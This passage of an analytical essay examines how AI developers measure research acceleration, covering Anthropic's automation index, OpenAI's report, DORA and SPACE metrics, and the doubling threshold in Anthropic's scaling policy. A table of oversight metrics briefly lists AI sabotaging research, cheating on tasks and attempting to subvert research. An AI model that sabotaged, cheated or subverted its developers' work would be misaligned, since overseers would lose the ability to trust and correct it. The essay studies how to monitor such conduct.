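Part of the jump may come from the threshold. Suppose that Claude did 45% of the work on many tasks in February and 55% by August. That modest change could have moved each of those tasks from "large chunks" to "most of the task". An average of all the levels would have moved more smoothly, but it would treat the step from AL1 to AL2 as equal to the step from AL3 to AL4, which we have no particular reason to assume.

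### Would other raters also get 26%?

Anthropic compared the ratings of the judge, Claude, with those of its staff. Claude and staff gave the same level 59% of the time, compared with 35% for pairs of staff. Ratings were within one level of each other 97% of the time.

Claude agreed with staff more often than they agreed among themselves, but the agreement figures are weaker evidence of good judgement than they look. A rater can get this result just by staying near the middle. Suppose that staff ratings are random, with half at AL3, a quarter at AL2 and a quarter at AL4. Two members of staff will then agree 37.5% of the time. A judge that always answers AL3 will agree with a member of staff 50% of the time and never be more than one level out. Claude did better than this judge and evidently did not rate everything AL3.

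Agreement to within one level also does little to show that the headline is accurate, because the headline depends on a single boundary. Suppose there are 100 equally important tasks, Claude's judge puts 26 of them at AL4, and staff would never differ from the judge by more than one level. The headline would still fall from 26% to 16% if staff put 10 of those tasks at AL3, or rise to 36% if they instead moved 10 tasks up from AL3.

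Even unbiased errors would not cancel, because many more tasks are at AL3 than at AL4. Suppose that of 100 tasks, 65 are truly at AL3 and 25 at AL4, and that the judge misclassifies one in ten tasks from each level as the other. On average, 6.5 tasks would move up and 2.5 would move down, so the reported share at AL4 would be 29% instead of 25%.

Function points look more reliable than this, but the comparison is not quite fair because Kemerer compared totals, in which errors on individual files can cancel out, while Anthropic's figures compare single ratings. A closer equivalent would be for two groups of staff to rate the whole list independently and compare their headline percentages. If one group got 20% and the other 30%, the rise since February would still be clear, but a rise of 3 percentage points next month would not.

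### The weight of each task

Any claim about a percentage of "the work" needs a weight for each part, and the choice of weights can matter as much as it did for Albrecht. Suppose research consists of ten tasks and Claude leads three of them. If every task counts equally, Claude leads 30% of the work. If those three are quick chores that take a tenth of the staff's time, it leads 10% by time. Its share could be even lower if tasks are weighted by importance, since choosing the right experiment may take an afternoon and determine the value of a month's work.

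The way tasks are divided can change how much each kind of work counts. Splitting one of the seven tasks that people lead into five lowers Claude's share from three of ten (30%) to three of fourteen (21%), though the work hasn't changed. Epoch AI split a task whenever AI might plausibly automate its parts at very different times, and it made finer distinctions around decisions that need research "taste", such as whether to scale up a training recipe. Those rules are sensible for tracking what AI can do, but giving every entry on such a list equal weight would skew the total towards the work that people disagree about most.

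OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published eleven days before Anthropic's index, shows how different the weights can be. OpenAI sorted the tokens (small pieces of text) that its coding agents produced into Epoch AI's six groups, but did not use Epoch's scale. Code for research and infrastructure was the largest category in January. By August every category had grown, with notable increases in technical help and the monitoring of training runs, while high-level planning remained a tiny share of the tokens. Tokens have the same fault as lines of code. A decision to abandon a failing project may take one sentence, and the code for the next project may take thousands of lines, so planning would be a tiny share of tokens even if AI did all of it.

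### A fixed list when the work is changing

Anthropic had a good reason to freeze its list, because in a new survey the share of work that Claude leads could appear to fall as Claude improved. Suppose staff spend 40 of every 100 hours on coding that Claude leads and 60 hours on everything else. If Claude improves until the coding takes them only 10 hours, coding would be 10 of 70 hours in a new survey, and Claude's share would appear to have fallen from 40% to 14%. With the list and its weights frozen, the share stays at 40%. OpenAI expects this kind of shift in its own research, with the tasks that are hardest to automate taking up more and more of researchers' effort.

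The drawback is that a frozen list matches people's actual work less each month. New tasks will appear as staff hand over old ones. According to Park's (2026) post on a Korean forum for AI developers, *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개*, about 30,000 agents were active at once in August on Anthropic's most heavily used internal platform. Managing that many agents could easily create human work that hardly existed in July. Other tasks may disappear. Epoch AI gives the example of writing a memo to summarise findings, which AI systems might not need if they can communicate in other ways. It also warns that future AI might make progress in ways that look nothing like today's research, in which case a list of today's tasks would miss most of what mattered.

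The February figure presumably applies the July list to earlier work, which creates a different problem. If staff took up some of July's tasks only because Claude had become able to lead them, those tasks raise the August figure even though Claude didn't take them over from people. The dashboards and one-off checks that add to the count of merged lines could raise the August figure in the same way.

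Function points had the same problem, but it developed more slowly. Albrecht's categories fitted the business software of the 1970s, and counters later had to work out how to apply them to websites and other programs he had not considered. They had years to agree on new rules. Anthropic's index went from almost nothing to a quarter in six months, so the company may have to replace its list often. Each time, it will need to rate the same month with both lists to show how much of any change comes from the switch.

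### Who does the rating

Companies sometimes pay software suppliers by the function point, which gives suppliers a reason to overcount. In response, the industry founded an international users' group in 1986, which publishes a counting manual and certifies counters. A buyer who distrusts a count can hire someone else to repeat it from the same specification.

Nobody outside Anthropic can yet do that with the automation index, because the specification is in effect the company's internal records. Anthropic is measuring itself, and its own model both gathers the evidence and grades it. The grades are not necessarily inflated, since the comparison with staff is a real check, and staff know things about their work that the records leave out. But Claude leaves a detailed log when it carries out a task, while a researcher who spends the morning deciding what the task should be may leave one Slack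 message. A judge working from those records could easily give Claude too much of the credit, and a second Claude model could make the same mistake.

Park suggests two remedies, a common method for all AI developers and a check on the judge by a third party or another company's model. Using another company's model would be easier because it could rate the same records, but it might share Claude's bias towards work that leaves a log. Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several outside organisations, give them access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams, and have them monitor these figures. They could rerun the ratings and also interview researchers, which is the better way to find work that left no record.

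The choice of judge will matter more over time. Anthropic intends to publish the measures regularly, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026). If a newer version of Claude becomes the judge and is slightly more likely to rate borderline work AL4 instead of AL3, the index will rise even if nobody works differently. To keep the series comparable, Anthropic would have to keep the same judge as well as the same list, or have the new judge rate the earlier months again.

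### Measuring tasks in human hours

OpenAI's report uses something closer to a true unit of size. It groups the tasks that researchers give to coding agents by how long a person would need to do them, as estimated by an AI classifier. This avoids some of Albrecht's difficulties. The route planner would count as a bigger job than the address form because it would take a person longer, and nobody has to decide how many points an algorithm deserves. The task also doesn't count as bigger when the agent gives a longer answer.

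OpenAI found that success rates generally rose from January to July across several of these size groups. Agents still needed a lot of help, and over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group involved at least one human intervention. OpenAI also announced that it had met its goal of building an automated "research intern". It defines this partly in human time, as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

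An hour is a familiar unit, but the number of hours a task would take is still an estimate, and it depends on who does the task. A researcher who wrote the training code might fix a bug in it in an hour, while a new colleague might need eight. The estimate is hardest to interpret for tasks that no person would have done, like Claude's 800 fixes at Anthropic.

The success rates are also limited because OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome its classifier could not determine. Those tasks are probably harder than average, or at least vaguer, and research has many like them. The hours don't measure time saved either, because an intervention might be a one-line correction or an afternoon of debugging. If an eight-hour task needs three hours of human attention, the AI saves at most five hours.

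One OpenAI figure uses hours differently, to measure how long agents run. In mid-August OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour, where an agent-workday is eight hours of an agent running. Before June, agents ran for less total time than people worked. Running time is an input, so the figure doesn't show that the organisation now has about four times its former workforce. An agent that ran for eight hours may have done ten minutes' worth of useful work or a month's. If OpenAI released a model that did exactly the same work in half the time, the figure would drop from 3.1 to 1.55, so a better tool would get a worse score, as in Jones's paradox.

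OpenAI writes that figures such as the amount of code are easy to gather but hard to interpret, while measures closer to research progress, such as how often agents succeed, are difficult to develop and validate. It also reports evidence that doesn't require a unit of work. Researchers have been posting fewer requests for technical help in one of the main internal support channels, and a team that used to hold office hours for troubleshooting has stopped because too few people came. OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that has taken up the requests. These changes can't be converted into an uplift, but they are evidence that researchers spend less time waiting for colleagues, which neither function points nor an automation index would measure.

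## Does measuring delivery speed and stability work better than measuring output?

Waiting is also central to the best-known modern measures of software teams. They track how quickly a team's changes reach users and how often those changes go wrong, rather than how much software the team produces.

These measures come from DORA (DevOps Research and Assessment), a programme that grew out of research by Nicole Forsgren, Jez Humble and Gene Kim in 2013. DevOps means having the people who write software work closely with the people who run it. The three published their findings in a 2018 book, *Accelerate*, and DORA became part of Google Cloud that year. In the foreword to DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025), Kim recalls that releasing new software once took hundreds of risky manual steps, so companies dared to do it only once a year. The early research suggested that small,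 frequent releases were more reliable.

### Why speed and stability go together

Suppose the team behind the online shop made 20 deployments in four weeks, meaning that it put new or changed code into live use 20 times. Nathen Harvey, who leads DORA, sorts its five measures into two groups in *DORA’s software delivery performance metrics*. The shop's results might look like this:

| Group | Measure | What it is | The shop |
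|---|---|---|---|
| Throughput | Deployment frequency | how often the team deploys | 5 a week |
| Throughput | Change lead time | time from committing a change (saving it in the code's shared history) to running it live | 2 days |
| Throughput | Failed deployment recovery time | time to recover from a deployment that needs immediate repair | 3 hours |
| Instability | Change fail rate | share of deployments that need immediate repair | 2 of 20 (10%) |
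| Instability | Deployment rework rate | share of deployments that are unplanned responses to a problem in the live system | 3 of 20 (15%) |

DORA measures both speed and failures because a measure of speed alone would reward a team for skipping tests, and a measure of failures alone would reward it for hardly ever changing anything.

Writing wordier code doesn't raise any of the five measures, and they can give a very different result from counting output. Faros AI, which sells tools for measuring engineering teams, found in *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025* that AI assistants were associated with 98% more merged pull requests and 21% more completed tasks, but that delivery measures for whole organisations stayed flat. A company that counted only merged pull requests would have concluded that its output had almost doubled.

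But delivery speed is not productivity, as the software consultant James Shore insists in *Measuring AI's Impact on Delivery Speed* (2026). Like function points, the five measures don't account for whether anyone needed the work.

Change lead time also leaves out the time spent writing code, which is where AI coding tools help most. Suppose a change takes three days to write and then two days to review and release. If AI cuts the writing to one day, users get the change in three days instead of five. The lead time is still two days, because it is measured from when the programmer commits the code.

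### Do fast teams really break less?

DORA's best-known finding is that speed and stability tend to go together, and it calls the supposed trade-off between them a myth. In its 2025 survey, DORA identified seven groups of teams, and the two that did well on both speed and stability made up about 40% of respondents.

This finding is about differences between teams, so it doesn't follow that any particular team can speed up safely. Good automated tests let a team deploy often and catch most of its mistakes. If a manager orders a team without such tests to deploy twice as often, the team will probably break more. The pattern also has exceptions. About 15% of respondents were in a group with stable software but fairly slow delivery.

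*A history of DORA's software delivery metrics* (Harvey, 2026) reports that in the first study, in 2014, the change fail rate did not correlate significantly with the other measures, so the researchers left it out of their overall score. A year later they brought it back as a measure of stability, alongside recovery time. The 2014 result is a good reason to report failures separately rather than combine them with speed in a single score, because the two may not move together.

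DORA has since changed its definitions. In 2023 it narrowed recovery time to failures caused by a software change, which excludes events such as a data centre losing power. In 2024 it added the rework rate. It now groups recovery time with throughput, which makes sense because a team that can deploy quickly can also deploy a repair quickly. So "stability" does not mean quite the same thing in a 2016 report as in a 2025 one.

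### How DORA gets its evidence

DORA's figures come mostly from surveys, not from companies' systems. Nearly 5,000 people answered its survey in June and July 2025. DORA recruited them through blog posts, emails, social media and a panel that filled gaps in the sample. It also interviewed 78 people in depth over the preceding year.

Respondents choose from ranges, which for the change fail rate include 4–8%, 8–16% and 16–32%. A team whose rate rose from 9% to 15% would give the same answer as before. The ranges are good enough to distinguish a team that deploys daily from one that deploys twice a year, but they would miss many of the changes a manager cares about.

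DORA then groups respondents with similar answers. In 2025 it grouped them by eight characteristics, including throughput, instability, burnout and product quality. One group, the "legacy bottleneck", regularly updates unstable systems and spends much of its time reacting to problems. The analyst firm RedMonk (2025) points out that the groups change from year to year and that the new profiles make progress hard to track.

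To study how two things are related, such as AI use and delivery speed, DORA's researchers draw a diagram of what they think causes what. They check that questions meant to measure the same thing get similar answers, and that the relationships in the diagram fit the data. They then estimate how the outcome differs between people who are alike in the other respects shown on the diagram. For instance, if well-funded teams use more AI and also have better tests, the researchers can compare teams with similar resources.

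### Four objections

DORA asks the same respondents to report both their delivery performance and their company's performance on things such as profitability and customer satisfaction. According to DX, a company that sells tools for measuring developers, the research behind *Accelerate* found that the best performers on delivery were about twice as likely to meet their company's targets. Some of that gap could come from optimistic respondents rating both highly.

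Suppose delivery has no effect on a company's success, but half of 100 respondents are optimists, who answer any question favourably 70% of the time. The rest are pessimists, who do so 30% of the time. On average, 50 people will report fast delivery, 35 of them optimists, and 58% of those 50 will say that their company meets its targets. Only 42% of the 50 who report slow delivery will say the same. Optimism alone makes the fast teams look 1.4 times as likely to work for a successful company.

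DORA replies that it picks questions most people can answer with reasonable accuracy, and that teams generally know how their delivery is changing without precise data. This defence is fair when a team is discussing its own work, but weaker when the answers are used as evidence of what makes companies profitable. An AI developer could avoid much of the problem by taking its delivery figures from its own systems.

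Critics also object that a survey finds correlations, not causes. DORA accepts that its conclusions depend on causal assumptions and publishes its method so that others can dispute them. But adjusting for known differences doesn't account for causes missing from the analysis, and a single survey often can't show which of two things came first. For example, successful companies may have more money to spend on good delivery systems.

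Comparing different kinds of software is also a problem. A team can update a website many times a day, while a bank's central system may need weeks of checks before an update. Harvey agrees that such comparisons mislead, and advises teams to compare one application with its own past. He also warns against combining figures across teams. Suppose the shop's website has 20 deployments a month, of which 5% fail, and its payment system has 5, of which 20% fail. The combined rate is 2 failures in 25, or 8%. If AI raises the website's deployments to 80 and nothing else changes, the combined rate drops to 5 in 85, or about 6%. The company looks more stable even though neither system has improved and failures have risen from 2 a month to 5. An AI company that published one fail rate for all its code could make the same mistake.

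The last objection is that teams can split their work to raise the count. Third Bit's *Twelve Ways to Be Wrong About AI-Assisted Coding* warns that developers make more and smaller commits when they know someone is counting them. Harvey responds that deployment targets invite gaming, and that teams should use several measures chosen so that gaming one tends to worsen another.

Unfortunately, speed and fail rate don't pull against each other here. Suppose a team makes ten changes a week and each has a 10% chance of containing a serious fault. If the team releases them all together, the chance that the release fails is

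1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 65%

If a team that releases ten changes together each week starts releasing them one at a time, its deployment frequency rises tenfold and its fail rate falls to 10%. Yet on average one faulty change still reaches users each week.

Some of this improvement is real. DORA recommends small releases because they are easier to understand and repair, and users no longer have to wait for the weekly release. But a team could split one feature into five deployments that are useless until the last one arrives. Counting failures per week as well as per deployment would at least show that users had no fewer failures.

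### What happened when AI tools arrived

DORA's 2024 survey associated every 25% increase in AI adoption with 1.5% lower delivery throughput and 7.2% more instability. *Latest DORA Report Surfaces Limited Gains From AI and Platform Engineering* reports that the survey also linked AI with modest gains of 7.5% in documentation quality, 3.4% in code quality and 3.1% in review speed. Developers seemed to be working better while delivery got worse. One possible reason is that AI makes it easy to write large changes, which are harder to release safely.

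By 2025, 90% of respondents used AI at work. Those who had adopted it more fully now reported higher throughput, but they also still reported more instability. All the estimated effects were small, at most about a fifth of a standard deviation.

DORA suggests that throughput recovered because people had learned to use the tools and the tools had improved. That is plausible, but some of the reversal may come from a change in how DORA measured AI adoption. The new measure combined how much people relied on AI, how often they used it and how much they trusted its output, so the size of the new results can't be compared with those from 2024.

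Including trust in the adoption score creates another difficulty, because people whose AI tools work well will trust them more, so they will score higher on adoption and probably also report better results. This could produce a link between adoption and throughput even if AI had not sped up anyone's delivery. It can't so easily explain why higher adoption went with less stable delivery, so the instability finding is more credible, especially as it appeared in both years. People who trust AI too readily may release more faults, but that would still be a real harm from how people use the tools.

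DORA also tested the common claim that instability matters less when teams have AI because they can repair faults so quickly, and found no evidence for it. Instability was associated with worse products and more burnout regardless of how much people used AI.

Harvey told TechTarget that he was not surprised that throughput improved first, because the pressure is always to move faster. A 2026 survey could have shown whether stability was catching up, but DORA announced around the start of September that it would not run a survey or publish an annual report this year, according to *DORA Is Pausing the Survey* (Circei, 2026).

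DORA's main publication of 2026 is instead a guide to calculating the return on spending on AI. According to DevOps Paradox's *What the DORA AI ROI Report Really Says* (2026), the guide describes a dip in productivity in the first one to three months, followed by a rise. The blog post *The J-Curve Is Not a Waiting Game* (7ynk3r, 2026) cites several of the guide's figures, including a change fail rate that rises from 5% to 6% after a company adopts AI. These rates are values in DORA's model, not new survey results, but they show why totals should be reported alongside rates. If a team also went from 100 deployments to 200, its failures would rise from 5 to 12.

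Two of the other figures are hard to reconcile. 7ynk3r reports that monthly incidents rose by nearly 60% and incidents per pull request rose by 242%. If both figures described the same teams, those teams would be merging fewer than half as many pull requests as before, which is not what people expect from AI. The figures probably come from different samples or from different ways of counting incidents.

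More recent data from companies' systems suggest a different pattern from DORA's. *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem* (Confident Commit, 2026) describes an analysis by CircleCI, which sells automated testing, of more than 22 million test and build runs from August. Success rates on teams' main code had recovered from a five-year low, and developers were repairing broken code sooner, but most teams were not shipping any faster. This doesn't refute DORA's finding, because a test that fails before release is not a failed deployment, but it suggests that DORA's 2025 results may already be out of date. Those results were largely about chatbots and code completion, since 61% of respondents never let AI work as an agent with little supervision.

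Neither kind of data can isolate what AI contributed. Shore proposes an experiment in which a team estimates how long each task will take, then randomly decides whether to use AI for it. If tasks typically take twice their estimate without AI and exactly their estimate with it, AI has doubled the team's speed. The team has to estimate first, because people who expect to use AI will give lower estimates. An AI developer could run this experiment on research tasks too, though some researchers would resent doing half of them without AI.

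### Deployments and experiments

Harvey includes large language models among the products that DORA's measures suit. That is reasonable for a chatbot that a company updates every week, but most AI research experiments never reach a user. The nearest equivalents for research would be the number of experiments launched per week, the time from idea to result, and the share of runs that fail or need repeating.

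All three depend on what counts as one experiment. Suppose a researcher wants to know which of five learning rates (a setting that controls how much a model changes at each step of training) works best. Each run takes a day, and she has enough chips for one run at a time. The third run crashes and she repeats it, so the work takes six days. She could log it in two ways:

| | Logged as one experiment | Logged as five experiments |
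|---|---|---|
| Experiments completed | 1 | 5 |
| Average time from launch to result | 6 days | 1.2 days |
| Share that needed a repeat | 100% | 20% |

She did the same runs in the same order and got her answer on the sixth day either way. Splitting a deployment can get some changes to users earlier, but here only the log changes. The failure measure doesn't help detect this, because it improves along with the other two. A better unit would be the question the researcher is trying to settle, timed from when she starts on it until she decides what to do next. Staff could split questions too, but they would be less likely to do so by accident.

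Pairing measures of speed with measures of failure is still worthwhile. Anthropic's figure of eight times as many merged lines per engineer would be more informative if the company also reported the share of merged changes that staff had to reverse or urgently repair, and the total number of such repairs. For experiments, the equivalent is the share that researchers had to repeat because of a bug, a wrong setting or another mistake.

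DORA's idea of failure, however, doesn't apply to AI research. A failed deployment is always a fault, but an experiment that fails to improve a model may still produce a useful finding. Suppose a team runs 20 experiments, of which 4 crash, 12 show that an idea doesn't work and 4 show that one does. Its failure rate is 20% if only the crashes count and 80% if the negative results count too. A team that tried to reduce the second figure would stop testing ideas that might not work, which are often the ones most worth testing.

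Mistakes in research are also harder to notice. Customers complain within minutes if a deployment breaks the shop's checkout, but a bug that lets a model train on its test questions produces a high score, which looks like a success. A low rate of repeated experiments could therefore mean that a team makes few mistakes or that it catches few of them. To tell which, someone would have to rerun a random sample of the experiments that seemed to work. If a tenth of the reruns overturned the original conclusion, a company that had gone from 100 experiments a week to 500 could be reaching 50 wrong conclusions a week, up from 10.

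## Should acceleration be reported as one number or several?

A laboratory that reports its failures alongside its speed already publishes two numbers, and it could easily publish twenty. *The SPACE of Developer Productivity* (Forsgren, Storey and colleagues, 2021) argued against looking for "one metric that matters". Nicole Forsgren had helped create DORA's measures of delivery, but SPACE places those in only one of its five dimensions, efficiency and flow.

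| Dimension | Example measure |
|---|---|
| Satisfaction and well-being | whether developers would recommend their team to others |
| Performance (the outcome of the work) | how reliable the software is, or how many customers use a feature |
| Activity | number of pull requests or code reviews completed |
| Communication and collaboration | how long a new colleague takes to get up to speed |
| Efficiency and flow | hours of work without interruption |

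Forsgren and colleagues recommend choosing measures from at least three dimensions and basing at least one measure on what people report. A company that already counts commits would learn little by also counting pull requests and hours of coding, since all three measure activity. It would learn more by asking engineers how productive they feel and timing how long pull requests wait to be merged.

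Activity needs to be reported alongside other measures because the same count can have opposite causes. Commits may go up because the tools got better, or because people are working evenings to make up for bad planning. When much of the industry began working from home in 2020, developers at many companies made more commits and merged code faster, while surveys and interviews found some developers close to burnout.

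The same work can be measured in several dimensions. For code review, a company could count the reviews each engineer completes (activity), judge how thoughtful the comments are (collaboration), and ask engineers whether they feel they do more than their share (satisfaction). At Anthropic, where human review has become a bottleneck, these three measures together would be more informative than the count of merged lines.

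Forsgren and colleagues want measures "in tension", so that a team can't easily improve one by neglecting the others. Protecting an engineer's time from interruptions, for example, can leave colleagues waiting for help. They also warn that a long list of measures confuses and discourages people, and that survey respondents in some cultures give higher ratings than those in others, so a difference between two offices' results may mean little.

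Anthropic's published figures follow the SPACE rule fairly well. The share of code that AI writes and the lines merged per engineer both measure activity, the staff estimates measure perception, and the capability trend is close to a measure of outcome. The figures include little about quality or how well people still understand the work.

SPACE helps a company choose productivity measures but not combine them. If a team merges more code, introduces more bugs and enjoys its work more, the framework doesn't settle whether the team became more productive. A manager needs to know about the bugs, which is a reason to report the measures separately, but still has to weigh all three results when deciding whether to renew the contract for the AI tool.

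### Back to a short list

Forsgren and Storey also co-wrote *DevEx: What Actually Drives Productivity* (2023). Its lead author, Abi Noda, explained on a podcast from DX, the company he runs, that DevEx focuses on developers' experience of their work. It considers how quickly they get feedback, how much they have to keep in their heads, and how easily they can stay absorbed in a task. It combines developers' opinions with data on the workflow. For example, a company might ask engineers whether the tests are too slow and also time the tests.

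By then managers had three frameworks to choose from, and DX reports that some had spent months or years going through dashboards. In response, DX combined DORA, SPACE and DevEx into the DX Core 4, which has four dimensions: speed, effectiveness, quality and business impact. The main measure of speed is "diffs per engineer", the number of code changes merged divided by the number of engineers.

That choice was contentious because it put an activity count back at the top of the list, in a framework that shares authors with SPACE. DX argues that the other three dimensions counterbalance speed, and it advises against applying the measure to individuals. This is reasonable for a company that looks at all four. But changes per engineer is the easiest of the four to quote by itself, and AI tools have made it less informative. Faros AI's data linked these tools with many more merged pull requests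 but no better delivery.

DX also has a commercial interest in the Core 4, since it sells software and surveys for collecting the framework's measures. These include DX's own index of developer experience, which the Core 4 uses to measure effectiveness. DX credits the framework with gains of 3% to 12% in engineering efficiency across more than 300 companies, but these are DX's figures about its own customers, some of which may have improved for other reasons.

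### What a total hides

The main argument for several numbers is that no single one tracks the whole, and each can expose faults in the others. Combining them into a total throws that away, and the total can depend more on the weights than on the work. Take a laboratory that scores itself from 0 to 100 on three measures:

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Speed: research questions settled | 50 | 80 |
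| Reliability: conclusions that hold up when someone repeats the experiment | 90 | 70 |
| Understanding: how well staff say they can follow the work | 70 | 60 |
| **Total with half the weight on speed, a quarter on each of the others** | **65** | **72.5** |
| **Total with half the weight on reliability, a quarter on each of the others** | **75** | **70** |

Someone forecasting how soon AI capabilities will arrive could reasonably give speed the most weight and conclude that 2026 was the better year. Someone worried about wrong conclusions could just as reasonably give reliability the most weight and prefer 2025. Both can see from the three separate scores that the laboratory got faster and less careful.

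Publishing the weights doesn't fully solve this, because the choice of scale also affects how much each measure counts. If the laboratory had required twice as many settled questions for a speed score of 100, its speed scores would have been 25 and 40. With half the weight on speed, both years would then score 52.5 overall, showing no improvement.

Real measures of AI disagree in much the same way. Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report described an unreleased system called Model 2. Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, says in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it was only 1.5 points ahead on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. He put that at about a month of progress. But on a test of how well models can substitute for Anthropic's own researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8%, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. He guesses that Anthropic built it for internal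 work and did not give it many general skills. Someone using only the composite score to judge whether AI is speeding up research would have missed the more relevant change.

A single number also loses its qualifications when people repeat it. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast, but the estimate applied to well-defined tasks. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) leaves out that qualification and reports that Anthropic is developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year ago.

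### Why a single number is still useful

A commitment to act at some level of acceleration requires a yes-or-no answer about whether that level has been reached. The rule can use several measures, for instance by taking effect when any three of five pass a set level, but people have to agree in advance how to combine them. This is the same problem as choosing weights, and if they wait until the results are in, everyone may be tempted to argue for the weights that suit them.

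A single number is also easier to check against later results. If a laboratory claims that its rate of progress has doubled, its models a year later should be about where the old trend would have put them after two years. It is much harder to say what results would contradict a dashboard on which six measures rose and four fell.

A company that tracks several measures may also be tempted to publish only the ones that improved. Suppose it tracks 14 unrelated measures with no real trend, each as likely to improve as to get worse in a given year. There is a 91% chance that at least five will improve that year, which is enough to announce progress. A company that always reports the same single figure can't select its results this way.

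But the company could also pick its single figure from the same 14 measures, so to protect readers it has to commit to a measure before it knows the results. It can do the same with a list by fixing the measures in advance and publishing all of them, however they turn out. This avoids the worst faults of both approaches, provided that one measure on the list is designated as the trigger for any rule.

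### Fourteen metrics for AI research

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, March 2026) is the closest counterpart to SPACE for AI laboratories. It proposes 14 metrics and sorts them by whether they could reveal the extent of automation, the pace of AI progress, or the state of oversight. Oversight means that people understand the research and keep informed control of it. For oversight, the gap between how much the work needs and how much it gets matters most.

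| Metric | Extent | Progress | Oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. AI's scores on tests of research tasks | ✓ | ✓ | |
| 2. Scores of AI alone, people alone and both together | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| 3. How often safeguards catch an AI told to sabotage research | | | ✓ |
| 4. Tests for misaligned behaviour, such as cheating on a task | | | ✓ |
| 5. Yearly fall in the computing power needed to reach a given score | ✓ | ✓ | |
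| 6. Staff surveys on AI use and productivity | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| 7. AI's part in high-stakes decisions | ✓ | | ✓ |
| 8. How researchers spend their time | ✓ | | ✓ |
| 9. Share of AI's output that has defects | | | ✓ |
| 10. Real attempts by AI to subvert research | | | ✓ |
| 11. Number of researchers and the spread of their performance | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| 12. How computing power is divided among activities | ✓ | | |
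| 13. Computing's share of research spending | ✓ | | |
| 14. What AI may do without human approval | ✓ | | ✓ |

The list includes neither the share of code written by AI nor merged lines per engineer. Chan and colleagues don't combine its 14 metrics into a total, because they expect each metric to make up for weaknesses in the others. The number of researchers, for example, could fall because AI is replacing them, or rise because AI makes each of them more valuable until automation is complete. Records of how researchers spend their time would help show which is happening. Two metrics can also reveal a problem together that neither would reveal alone. For example, AI might be taking a larger part in decisions such as whether to launch a training run while more of its output has defects.

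Fourteen measures are far more than the handful that Forsgren and colleagues recommend, but Chan and colleagues don't ask everyone to collect them all. They advise companies to compare how fast AI is automating safety research and capabilities research, starting with tests and staff surveys. For oversight, companies can most easily start by tracking AI's part in big decisions, how researchers spend their time, and the list of things AI may do without approval. Tracking defects takes the most effort, because someone has to label which outputs came from AI and record when each defect was found. To measure the extent of automation, companies already have most of the data they need on staff numbers, computing power and spending.

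On this advice, governments should set up confidential reporting and perhaps publish only industry-wide totals. The best candidates for such reporting are AI's part in high-stakes decisions, attempts at subversion, how computing power is divided, and computing's share of spending. Outside researchers can estimate staff numbers and the use of computing power from public sources. They can also design surveys and build software that records how researchers spend their time.

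The case for confidential reporting is strong because the metrics companies are most willing to publish are not the most informative. Chan and colleagues rate staff surveys and test scores as low in sensitivity, and expect companies with good results to share them for marketing and recruitment. They rate AI's role in high-stakes decisions as highly sensitive, and defects and attempts at subversion as moderately to highly sensitive. If companies choose what to publish, the public will probably learn a lot about how productive staff feel but little about how often they miss AI's mistakes.

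### How 1.97 became "not yet"

The doubling threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses a single number. Cotra notes that the company can meet it by either expecting or observing a doubled pace of progress, and that a doubling caused by faster growth in computing power doesn't count. Anthropic clarified the definition in April after readers found its language about doubling unclear.

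Doubling the pace of progress matters because testing, safeguards and laws don't automatically speed up with the models. If a safety assessment takes three months, a laboratory working at twice the pace will make what used to be six months of progress before the results arrive. METR calls a doubling an early warning threshold, and a laboratory could cross it well before AI could do all of the research.

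Crossing a threshold used to have more definite consequences. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the original policy required particular safeguards at each level of capability, and that Anthropic committed to pause if it couldn't put them in place in time. Anthropic replaced that policy in February 2026, so reaching a factor of two in August would not in itself have stopped development.

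In the public version of its August report, Anthropic said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two, which Anthropic thought more likely to be too high than too low, but Anthropic also considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR used numbers in the private version to calculate that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

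The public statement was literally true of 1.97, but no measurement of AI progress is precise enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2. If an index used to rise by 10 points a year and now rises by 19.7, the ratio is 1.97. Had the earlier rate been 9.8 points, the ratio would be 2.01. Even with a fairly small standard error of 0.2, an estimate of 1.97 would leave about a 44% chance that the true value was above 2. An estimate of 2.03 would raise that chance to only 56%, but it would change the public answer from "not yet" to "yes".

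The stakes were lower than they might seem because METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but the wording did affect how much warning outsiders got. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) covered the report on 14 August, and METR's review came out on 5 November. In the twelve weeks between, outsiders who relied on the public wording could not tell whether "not yet" meant 1.3 or 1.97. A government deciding whether to prepare for automated research would treat those figures very differently.

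Other estimates show how much the answer depends on the choice of indicator. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites a speedup of at least 1.5 from the September safety report for Claude Opus 5.5, and about 1.7 from the report for a Haiku model. The estimate rose to about 1.9 when the analysis included more of Anthropic's unreleased models. All three are below the 1.97 that METR derived from the July figures, although few people think that progress slowed in the autumn. A company with several defensible indicators between 1.5 and 2 can report a speedup below its threshold for a long time by choosing among them, even in good faith.

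Mowshowitz is right that developers should honour their thresholds even when they think a particular crossing shouldn't count, since a commitment is meant to bind them when it is inconvenient. But a literal reading would not have helped here, because 1.97 is less than 2. The rule also has to specify which indicator counts and how sure the company must be that a threshold has been crossed. An early warning should go off as soon as a doubling is plausible, and METR's reading of the evidence would have met that standard.

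Several smaller steps would make the rounding matter less. A developer could commit to monthly reporting at 1.5, an outside review at 1.75 and stronger safeguards at 2. With an estimate of 1.97, the reporting and the review would already have begun, and only the safeguards would still be in dispute.

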